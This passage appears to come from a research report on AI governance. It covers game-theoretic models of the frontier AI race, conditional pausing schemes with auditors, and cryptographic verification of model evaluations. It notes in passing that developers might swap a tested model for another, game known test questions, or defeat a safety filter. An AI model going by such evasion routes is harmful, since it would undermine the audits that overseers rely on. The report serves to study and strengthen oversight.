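Removing the contest for the prize therefore closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, if this change is made first. If developers already counted all the danger they created, it would close only 39 per cent. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, but this average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

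Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is 27 per cent of the improvement a rule for all three would bring. Gan also considers the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. The chance would be 4 per cent if they made the same safety effort under a common rule on speed.

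Gan set the importance of the prize so that racing developers would spend exactly half of their computing power on research, which partly builds in the conclusion that the prize drives the race. A more serious limit is that each developer sets its research share only once, so it cannot slow down only as long as its rivals do, or speed up to punish one that cheats. The model therefore shows how strong the temptation to race is, but not whether repeated dealings would overcome it.

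### A pause that becomes harder to protect

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets the parties respond to cheating and asks how much time they have to do so. Two states, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause for 36 months. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it started after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the visible gap would not have changed.

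In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one state advances and its rival does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. For monitoring to work at the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of discovering the follower's programme within 12 months is enough. The follower would then expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, from advancing, the same as from complying.

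Reaching the same chance of discovery in less time requires more intensive monitoring. Neither state will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the time left to respond falls to 6.9 months. Halving the cost would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the agreement also committed both states to the same verified safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

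Similar rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement to hold even at the start. Leading AI companies may be closer to this case than to Gan's main example. If so, a pause among them would need cheap and frequent inspection from the first day.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. But in the underlying scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the highest level of capability first after restarting, so the shrinking time to respond matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

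### Why the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies can restrain each other without outside help, while the developers in Gan's contest race despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Much of the difference comes from whether a company can respond to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so each responds once it can see the other cheating. The developers in Gan's contest cannot respond, and each month a developer saves also shifts some of its rivals' chance of winning to itself.

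The models also differ on whether greater danger helps firms cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more danger makes pacing easier, and above the upper boundary firms can pace without any threat of punishment. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that a firm does better by advancing secretly than by complying if its rival doesn't respond, so the pause always depends on the threat to restart. Gan then replaces the mild risks of the main example with those of the underlying scenario, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused than join that race, so the follower has nothing to fear from discovery and no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

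Greater danger makes a safety standard more stable if it deters a developer from breaking the standard to race ahead. If that developer still expects to profit by advancing alone, the danger mainly discourages its rival from responding.

### "I will if you will"

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed. Neither promised to pause, but a conditional commitment would be a promise to do so if every competitor did.

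*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, can overcome the prisoner's dilemma. In this report's first table, if A commits to following the rule whatever B does, B skips it because it gets 4 for skipping and 3 for following. If A commits to following the rule only if B does, B follows it because it gets 3 for following and 1 for skipping.

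Developer A can promise to follow a standard if developer B does, which works when A can see B's choice before acting. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which only one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's. If B makes the same promise to A, the promises become circular, and both developers keep their word whether both follow the standard or neither does.

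A trustee and a trigger date can keep two companies from each waiting for the other to act first. Each company signs a text that requires it to test for three weeks from 1 March if the trustee has the other company's signature by then. Each obligation depends on the other company's signature rather than its testing, so both companies can know whether they are bound before either has to act. Both must test if both have signed, but if only one has, neither has to test and the signer is no worse off than before. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that separate promises like these can be equivalent to a joint one. Companies could therefore reach a common standard while dealing only with the trustee, although the arrangement might still be unlawful.

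The signatures also have to bind, so a deposit held by the trustee would have to outweigh the gain from cheating. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) finds a similar condition in a model of companies choosing technologies, where prior commitments improve coordination only if they cost little enough to arrange and the compensation for breaking them is large enough.

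Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If companies A and B each promise to test for one week less than the other, no pair of testing periods satisfies both promises. The companies therefore need compatible terms before they sign, and a mediator can help them find those terms.

### How many have to join

With more than two developers, a promise also has to state how many others must join. Suppose there are five. Each one that follows the rule pays a cost of 2 and creates a benefit of 1 for each of the five, itself included. No developer would follow the rule alone, but if all five did, each would get 3. The rule binds the signatories only if their number reaches the participation threshold:

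| Threshold | Payoff to each signatory if the threshold is just met | Payoff to each developer outside | Holdouts the rule can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 3 | Two |
| Four | 2 | 4 | One |
| Five | 3 | No developer is outside | None |

With a threshold of three, the rule is likely to attract exactly three signatories. None of them will leave, because the rule would then lapse and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. A fourth developer would get 2 by joining but gets 3 by staying out. A threshold of five prevents this free riding and produces the best result, but it lets any developer veto the rule. The example also leaves out the risk that a holdout might take the signatories' customers while they are testing. The rule can address this risk by specifying which companies must sign instead of how many, so that nobody has to follow it until the most dangerous competitor has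 signed.

Incentives to keep a commitment can make it less important how many participants must join before it takes effect. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) models this with players who can join a commitment before deciding whether to contribute to a common good. When an institution rewarded compliance, cooperation could reach high levels whatever the minimum number of participants.

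An assurance contract applies the same principle to contributions. Each pledge becomes due only if enough others pledge, as on crowdfunding sites that take no money until a project reaches its target. This protects contributors from paying for a failure, but someone who expects the project to fail still has no reason to pledge. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which, if the project misses its target, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. A government or foundation could make a similar offer to developers that sign a standard early, and would pay nothing if enough others joined.

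Asking developers to sign a standard one by one raises a different problem, because each might examine it less carefully. *Sequential Fundraising and Mutual Insurance* (2020) studies investors who decide one after another whether to back a project of uncertain quality. When the project can go ahead only if all of them invest, each accepts it on weaker evidence than it otherwise would, because later investors can still stop a bad project. A full set of developers' signatures could likewise reflect less confidence in the standard than it appears to.

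### Promises that can read each other

A conditional promise may depend on a rival's promise, which in turn depends on the original one. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that the set of possible commitments is therefore recursive and potentially infinite. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to stop this regress, called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that acts for it and can read the other player's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's program could follow the rule if B's program is identical, line for line, and skip it otherwise. B's best reply is to submit the same program, which earns it 3 instead of 1. Both then follow the rule in a single round, without any threat of later punishment.

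A program that did the same thing in different words would fail the test, so this version requires an agreed text. It also requires that nobody can change a program after the other side has read it, whereas a company's managers can change their minds after a rival has read their promise. For the same protection, companies would need identical wording and a trustee with power over the outcome, such as control of a deposit that a company loses if it breaks its word.

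## Proposed schemes that run through a third party

Several researchers have designed schemes specifically for AI developers, and some companies may want one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories of a July letter on pacing AI development did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option to slow down later with a third party's support. One proposal would let an auditor tell developers when to stop. Another would charge developers for working together and spend the money on safety research.

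### An auditor that can call a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, such as the ability to develop new biological weapons. Each frontier model is tested, and a developer whose model fails stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

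A developer that stops loses less ground when its rivals pause too, so it has less reason to ignore a bad test result. But the pause then delays the rivals because of someone else's failure, and Alaga and Schuett expect them to want to restart first. The proposal also leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. A narrow definition of similarity would let a rival carry on with a model with the same capability but a different design.

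Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | What keeps developers to the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Developers publish their results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | Penalties in a joint contract | The developers together |
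| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor's contracts and access | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | An auditor | A regulator | Fines and legal powers | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" argues that the law should eventually require pauses, but considers a mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what society needs and what developers might accept. Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, so the developers never negotiate with one another. The contract lets the auditor test all the developer's frontier models and tell the other developers if one fails. The developer agrees to pause if one of its own models fails or the auditor reports a failure at another developer, and to resume only with the auditor's permission.

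The developers make these promises in parallel, and the auditor applies the same tests and thresholds to everyone. The arrangement may still break antitrust law, and according to Lawfare the risk depends on how firmly developers commit. It also gives one organisation the power to stop work worth billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept this only if they trust the auditor, the tests leave little to its judgement, and their main competitors join.

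An industry body could play a similar role without running tests. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require members to report failed tests and to pause when another member reports one. These rules would apply only to members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Amazon and Meta as members too, but not xAI.

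Developers could instead choose their own auditors, but this would make it harder to apply the same threshold to everyone. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that has fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, while a leader might do so to delay its competitors. A pause that stops only models above a certain level helps developers that are behind, because they can approach that level while the leader waits, but a pause that stops everyone preserves the leader's lead.

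A contract may also fail to make a developer pause, because the developer can pay the penalty and carry on. To prevent this, the penalty would have to cover both the profit the developer would lose by pausing and the extra profit it could make by taking customers from rivals that had paused. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

They identify two further ways around the scheme. A developer might release a different model from the one the auditor tested, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did change between its outside evaluation and its release. Developers might also spend a pause improving their methods on small models, then advance suddenly when it ended. To prevent this, a pause would have to restrict research as well as large training runs, and research is harder to monitor.

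Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the scheme's benefits. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey shows support for the principle, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do when a rival's failed test interrupted its own release.

### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

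Joining a pausing scheme offers developers little immediate profit. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a matchmaker to give them a commercial reason to take part. The matchmaker would find pairs of developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research, and arrange the deal. It would charge a fee and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. "Pigouvian" in the title refers to charges that make people pay for the harm they cause others.

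Kapelko builds on an earlier model by Tan in which developers compete to deploy a system first. For example, suppose the first to deploy pays 1 and gets 80 per cent of a market, while the second gets 20 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, in which case neither earns anything and each loses 10. If the market is worth 2, the first developer expects to lose 0.56 and the second 0.64. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second.

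Kapelko calls the range of market values in which this happens the "Suicide Region". In the example it runs from about 1.85 to 2.78. It disappears if safety research reduces the chance of an unsafe system to about 3.3 per cent, and the matchmaker's fund is supposed to pay for that research.

Pooling computing power and data could easily speed up the race, as Kapelko accepts. More capable developers reach deployment sooner and have less time for safety research. The fee should therefore equal the expected damage from the lost time:

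fee = *λe*^(−*λτ*) × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ* × *D*

Here *λ* is the rate at which research makes the system safer, *τ* is the research time before deployment, *k* is the factor by which the deal multiplies the two developers' value, *μ* is the annual growth rate of that value, and *D* is the cost of a disaster. The first term is the extra risk from losing a year of research, and the second is the number of years lost.

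Suppose *λ* and *μ* are both 0.5 a year and developers plan four years of safety research. Losing research time then adds risk at a rate of 6.8 percentage points a year. A deal that raises the developers' value by 5 per cent counts as 0.2 years of lost time and adds about 1.4 points. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is about $13.5 billion. If each developer's AI business is worth $500 billion, the deal gains them $50 billion in total, so they still go ahead.

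Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee, but whether they do depends on the size of the disaster. With these numbers, the fee exceeds the gain from every deal once a disaster would cost more than about $3.7 trillion, and a global catastrophe could easily cost more than that. The correct fee would then stop all sharing, which might be the right outcome, but it would leave the safety fund empty. Kapelko also concedes that there is no agreed way to measure *D*.

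Two developers that met through the matchmaker could make their next deal directly and avoid the fee. The matchmaker would then exclude them from later deals. In the example, each developer saves about $6.8 billion by avoiding the fee once, but gives up a net gain of about $18.2 billion on every later deal. With one deal a year, a developer would keep paying the fee as long as a dollar next year was worth more than 27 cents to it today.

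This calculation assumes that exclusion ends a developer's chance to cooperate. But two developers that can deal directly once can probably do so again, so exclusion would end only their deals with others. Excluding them would also hurt the matchmaker, because five developers can form ten pairs, while three can form only three pairs.

Kapelko proves that the Suicide Region eventually disappears if deals keep coming at a steady rate, the fee stays fixed, money reliably improves safety and little of the funded research makes models more capable. The last assumption is the most fragile, because much alignment research also improves capabilities. If too much of the benefit goes to capabilities, safety can't catch up no matter how many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the benefit goes to capabilities, more deals eventually become counterproductive. Kapelko therefore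 wants the matchmaker to fund only projects whose results have a low correlation with general capability scores.

Kapelko's comparison between the fund and the race also has a gap. The estimate of how fast the leading developer advances includes capability gains that leak from funded research but leaves out the gains from the deals themselves. Two 5 per cent deals a year would add about ten percentage points to a developer's annual growth, so the fund might lose the race even if none of its research leaked.

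Participants would run the matchmaker themselves, voting on fees, grants and new members or delegating their votes to experts. All payments and decisions would be public, which would expose some abuses, but the companies that pay the fee would still have a reason to vote for a low one. The companies might also not need a matchmaker. Felstead's paper refers to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Kapelko cites the paper as an empirical estimate of how costly direct deals are, although its subject is antitrust law.

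An intermediary could give developers a reason to follow a safety standard by sharing safety tests and incident reports only with those that do. This would use the threat of exclusion without encouraging developers to pool their most powerful resources. The information would have to be valuable enough that developers would not want to lose access to it, and withholding it from a careless developer could itself cause harm.

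### A proxy negotiation, step by step

Both proposals leave much of the rule unwritten. Developers that disagree about its terms could use a proxy negotiation, in which representatives or an intermediary bargain on their instructions and the developers themselves do not meet. The procedure below combines mediation, conditional commitments and outside verification, and nobody has tried it on frontier developers. It uses the three developers from the earlier example: A wants at least 8 weeks of testing before release, B wants 5, and C wants 2 but would accept 3.

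Each company's board first gives its representative a written mandate, setting out what the representative may discuss and which promises need the board's approval. Without one, C's head of safety might accept three weeks and its chief executive might then back out of the deal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that a person approve any irreversible or high-value commitment an AI agent makes for a company. If the mandate leaked and A and B learned that C would accept three weeks, they would refuse anything shorter. C's board could leave the number out and vote on the final text, but it might then reject months of work.

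The mediator next interviews each company alone. C might explain that long tests would disrupt its monthly updates, which it would not want A to know. The mediator should check such claims against release schedules and test records. These interviews keep sensitive facts from rivals, but the mediator learns all of them and could reveal C's plans by asking A a careless question. A mediator who hears only from companies, or depends on one of them for money, may also start to see the problem as they do. Talking to outside safety researchers and taking money from several sources would reduce this risk.

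The mediator then writes a single draft agreement, known as a single negotiating text, and each company criticises it separately. American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. Because the draft belongs to the mediator, no company has to accept a rival's. Suppose the first version requires five weeks of testing for every release. C objects to delaying its monthly updates, and A objects that five weeks is too short for a dangerous model. The mediator might then propose three weeks for most new models, eight weeks for any that fails an early test, and no testing period for minor updates.

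Repeated revision can also weaken the text. If the mediator removes everything that any company dislikes, the result will be C's two weeks or less. The mediator could announce a minimum below which the talks will end, but a mediator who wants an agreement may not carry out that threat, as Kydd argued about mediators in general.

Once further changes stop improving the text, every company receives the same final version and sends a trustee a sealed acceptance or refusal by a fixed date. This prevents a company from waiting until the others have signed and then demanding one more concession. But it also makes refusal easier, because a company doesn't have to defend its answer in public. With so few companies, the answers may not stay secret. If company A accepts and the deal fails, A knows that B or C refused and can probably guess which.

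A participation threshold in the text protects A from having to test for three weeks while C does nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose one for a contract on outside supervision, which would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed. But if A, B and C must all accept, C can use its veto to press for weaker terms during drafting. If C refused, A and B could keep a shorter testing rule between themselves, though that would reward C for staying out.

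*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, asks whether individual researchers might also pledge to pause AI development under certain conditions. They would not need a mandate from their employers, but they would bear the risk personally.

If enough companies accept, the trustee publishes the text and all the signatures simultaneously, so nobody can revise a promise after reading a rival's. If too few accept, the trustee announces only that the attempt failed and destroys the answers. Companies may still interpret the published text differently. One might, for example, call a major new model an update to avoid testing it. The text therefore needs clear definitions and a named arbitrator. If the companies choose an arbitrator sympathetic to them, the rulings could weaken the rule.

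The companies also name a verifier in the agreement and specify what it may inspect and who receives its findings. If they left this until later, each could look for a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that companies do not assess themselves. The mediator should not be the verifier, because it has an interest in making the agreement look successful. Even a separate verifier could become too lenient if the companies could cut its fees or replace it, so they should fix its budget and term in advance.

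Even an honest verifier cannot keep a company in the agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They suggest that funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business, so that a company would have more to lose by leaving.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

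Developers may refuse a verifier the access it needs because they fear losing trade secrets, and the verifier may want to hide its test questions so that developers cannot train models to answer them. Researchers are working on two main ways to protect both sides.

The first uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator check the fingerprint, approve the code, and send in the model and the test questions. The enclave then releases only the agreed result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as a way for parties to share information for specific purposes. An enclave could also count the sealed acceptances in a proxy negotiation and report only whether they met the threshold.

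*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most advanced demonstration among these projects. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on private questions about hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The evaluator AVERI took part with the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only the old GPT-2 model and five sample questions.

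The Google test still required a lot of trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because rewriting the proprietary parts would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on what software the enclave was running. The model fitted on a single graphics processor, but frontier models may need many. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than computing does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves are better suited to limited checks on one processor than to complete frontier training runs.

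Enclaves could also stop a developer from passing a test with one model and selling another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a public log links a model's fingerprint to its test result, and users can check that their answers come from the same model. In the enclave, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 1.84 words or word fragments a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Newer hardware should narrow the gap, but users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

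The second approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes using these proofs in compliance audits. They do not require trusting a chip manufacturer, but they need far more computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving a single step of fine-tuning, or further training, took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The paper also lists a company's claim of 53 words or word fragments a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but the source is a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

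*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving a model's test result instead of its whole training. The developer first locks in the model with a cryptographic fingerprint, and only then does the auditor choose the questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. But the auditor must reveal the questions to the developer and would need new ones for the next audit. The paper estimates proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates combine measurements of the main operations on synthetic data and do not come from a complete audit.

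A valid proof can still give a misleading impression of safety. The method in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) can show that a named safety filter ran before an AI agent answered, but a malicious developer could have found a way to defeat the filter. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating their certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

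For the three-week testing rule, these methods could help confirm that a model passed an agreed test and that customers received the same model. A verifier would still need dated records to show that testing lasted three weeks, and access to the company to look for undeclared models.

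## Laboratory and field experiments

Nobody has run an experiment in which frontier developers negotiate a standard. The closest evidence comes from students, online workers and charity donors who faced simpler versions of the same choices, usually with at most a few tens of dollars at stake. These experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict when they know the rules and the payoffs. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do with billions at stake.

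### Honesty without more agreement

The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model reduces conflict by hearing each side privately and sometimes hiding what the other side said. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested this in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* with 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who earned $28 on average. In each round, a computer paired the players at random, privately assigned each to be strong or weak, and let them divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained, which went to the stronger player or were split evenly if both were equally strong.

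Every participant played three versions of the game. In the first, the two players told each other whether they were strong or weak, truthfully or not, and then made demands. In the second, they sent these messages to a computer, which applied the best rule from the theory and showed that rule on a screen. In the third, another participant acted as mediator and followed no fixed rule.

| Chance that a player is strong | Who receives the messages | Weak players who admit it | Pairs that agree |
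|---|---|---|---|
| One half | The opponent | 31% | 57% |
| One half | A human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| One half | The computer | 57% | 55% |
| One third | The opponent | 30% | 49% |
| One third | A human mediator | 49% | 40% |
| One third | The computer | 64% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to an opponent, which fits the theory. But the computer did not produce more agreements than direct talks did. The theory predicted that 88 per cent of pairs using the computer would agree when half the players were strong, and 78 per cent when a third were.

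Much of the shortfall in the first case came from strong players who refused an even split, the offer that does not reveal the opponent's strength. As in the earlier example, fighting is worth the same to them as the split if everyone is honest. But if 40 per cent of weak players claim to be strong, fighting earns strong players an average of about 51 points, slightly more than accepting. Strong players who had told the truth refused more than a third of these offers. Refusing made almost no difference to their own earnings, but each refusal destroyed 30 of the pair's 100 points.

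Casella and colleagues suggest that a mediator should leave some margin for error. In theory, a rule that never hid the opponent's strength would bring at most 80 per cent of pairs to agreement, but a few lies would not give strong players a reason to refuse. They did not test this rule. Similarly, a mediator drafting a safety standard could propose terms that each company clearly prefers to no deal, even if they are a little weaker than the strictest it might accept.

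The human mediators also found it hard to walk away. When both players claimed to be strong and half of all players were strong, the mediators walked out 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the computer's rule. This supports Kydd's doubt that a mediator who wants agreement would deliberately give up on one. However, these mediators were untrained and changed partners every round, so they could not build the reputation for firmness that a professional might have.

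Direct talks also reduced conflict in *Communication and Conflict Management* (2015), an experiment in which people repeatedly chose how much to spend on fighting over a prize. Most stopped spending after talking, even once they could no longer communicate. Adding a third party with the power to punish did not strengthen the effect. Talking helped less when the players could not divide the prize, so it may also help AI developers less if they think only one of them can win.

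Neither experiment shows that a mediator is useless to companies that refuse to talk directly, because their alternative to a mediator is no communication at all. Casella and colleagues included ten rounds without messages, but used them as practice and did not compare the results with those from mediation.

### Concessions announced in advance

A company that distrusts both its rivals and any mediator can still make the first move. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States or the Soviet Union to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side states that it wants to reduce tension, announces a small concession, makes it on schedule and invites the other side to reciprocate. It continues for a while even if the other side does not. It makes larger concessions if the other side responds, and retaliates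 in proportion if the other side takes advantage. Throughout, it keeps the ability to defend itself.

A developer could use GRIT by announcing a two-week delay to a minor release for outside testing, publishing the results and inviting its rivals to do the same. If a rival did so, the developer might promise four weeks of testing for its next major model. If a rival used the delay to take the developer's customers, the developer could return to its old schedule for one release and then repeat the offer.

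Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested GRIT on 32 groups and 32 individuals in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The players thought they faced another person, but each faced one of four programmed strategies. These included GRIT, with announcements and some retaliation, a strategy that made announcements in order to deceive, and tit-for-tat, which copied the player's previous choice. Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT could induce cooperation from groups as well as individuals, which matters because companies decide as groups.

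In a further experiment on GRIT, with 96 people, a simulated player cooperated half the time for ten rounds and then either continued that way or switched to GRIT. The results supported the prediction that GRIT would increase cooperation, even when the participant chose second and could safely exploit the simulated player's concession. In another experiment, with 120 people, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no further advantage.

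The simulated player had nothing to lose, so these experiments show how people respond to concessions but not whether a real competitor would keep making them. The payoffs also stayed the same from round to round, whereas a developer whose first two concessions went unanswered might already have lost a lead it could not recover.

### Pledges with a refund

A conditional commitment removes some of this risk. Economists have studied a similar protection, a refund if the project fails, in threshold public-goods games, where a group gets a shared benefit only if its members' contributions reach a fixed total. In the laboratory experiments reviewed in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002), refunds generally increased contributions, although the difference in one experiment was not statistically significant. The effect was larger when the threshold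 was relatively high.

List and Lucking-Reiley then tested refunds in a real appeal. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer for a university research centre. Depending on the group, the letters said that the university already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the money. Three groups were promised a refund if the appeal missed its target, and the other three were told that the centre would then spend the money on something else.

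The three groups with a refund gave $3,017 in total, 21 per cent more than the $2,492 from the three groups without one. The number of donors was almost the same, at 91 and 92 respectively, so the refund seems to have led donors to give more without attracting new ones.

Money already raised had a much stronger effect. When the university started with 67 per cent of the target instead of 10 per cent, the two groups at that level gave $3,260 in total instead of $581, and the share of households that gave rose from 3.7 to 8.2 per cent. Only the groups that started from 67 per cent reached their target. Donors may have thought success was more likely, or taken the earlier gifts as a sign that the project was worthwhile, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

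If developers behaved like these donors, having several signatures already would matter more than a clause protecting the first signatories. But donors do not compete, so a household that gives nothing gains no advantage over a neighbour who gives. A developer that sees two rivals sign a testing rule might instead see a chance to overtake them.

### A danger whose location nobody knows

Fear of a shared disaster could also hold developers back, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined how much this effect depends on knowing where the danger begins. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too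 few, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of the ten groups reached that threshold. The other two failed because one student in each contributed far less than promised. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost a student €6, much less than the €15 each student would lose if the group failed. When the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded.

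Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Groups contributed only 77 on average, and the loss was certain for nine groups in ten. Each chip beyond 100 reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. With the usual payment, the chip was worth €0.20 to each student and €2 to the group, but it cost the student who bought it €1. Everyone therefore wanted more chips but preferred that others buy them, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

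In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the same game shows how narrow the uncertainty must be. The students knew the range, and every threshold within it was equally likely:

| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
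| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The model predicts a sharp change between the second and third rows. Suppose a group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe, and one student considers withholding a €1 chip, which would save €0.95 after subtracting the lost payment. If the range is 145 to 155, withholding the chip raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, at an expected cost of €1.50. If the range is 140 to 160, the expected cost is €0.75, so the student gains on average by withholding it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to be the same data, so they are not a second confirmation.

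These games have only one round of contributions, whereas developers can learn more about the danger as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each person began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group contributed too little in total, every member lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

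Groups that knew they needed $120 contributed $119 on average, and nine in ten reached the target. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240 contributed $101, and three in ten reached $120. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, four groups in ten reached $120. When it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven did, but only two reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety. With only ten groups in each version, the rise to seven was not statistically significant, though the increase in contributions after the warning was.

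People also have to believe that the danger is likely. Milinski and colleagues ran the original version of this game in 2008, in which groups knew the target but faced different chances of losing everything if they missed it. About half the groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, but none did when it was 10 per cent.

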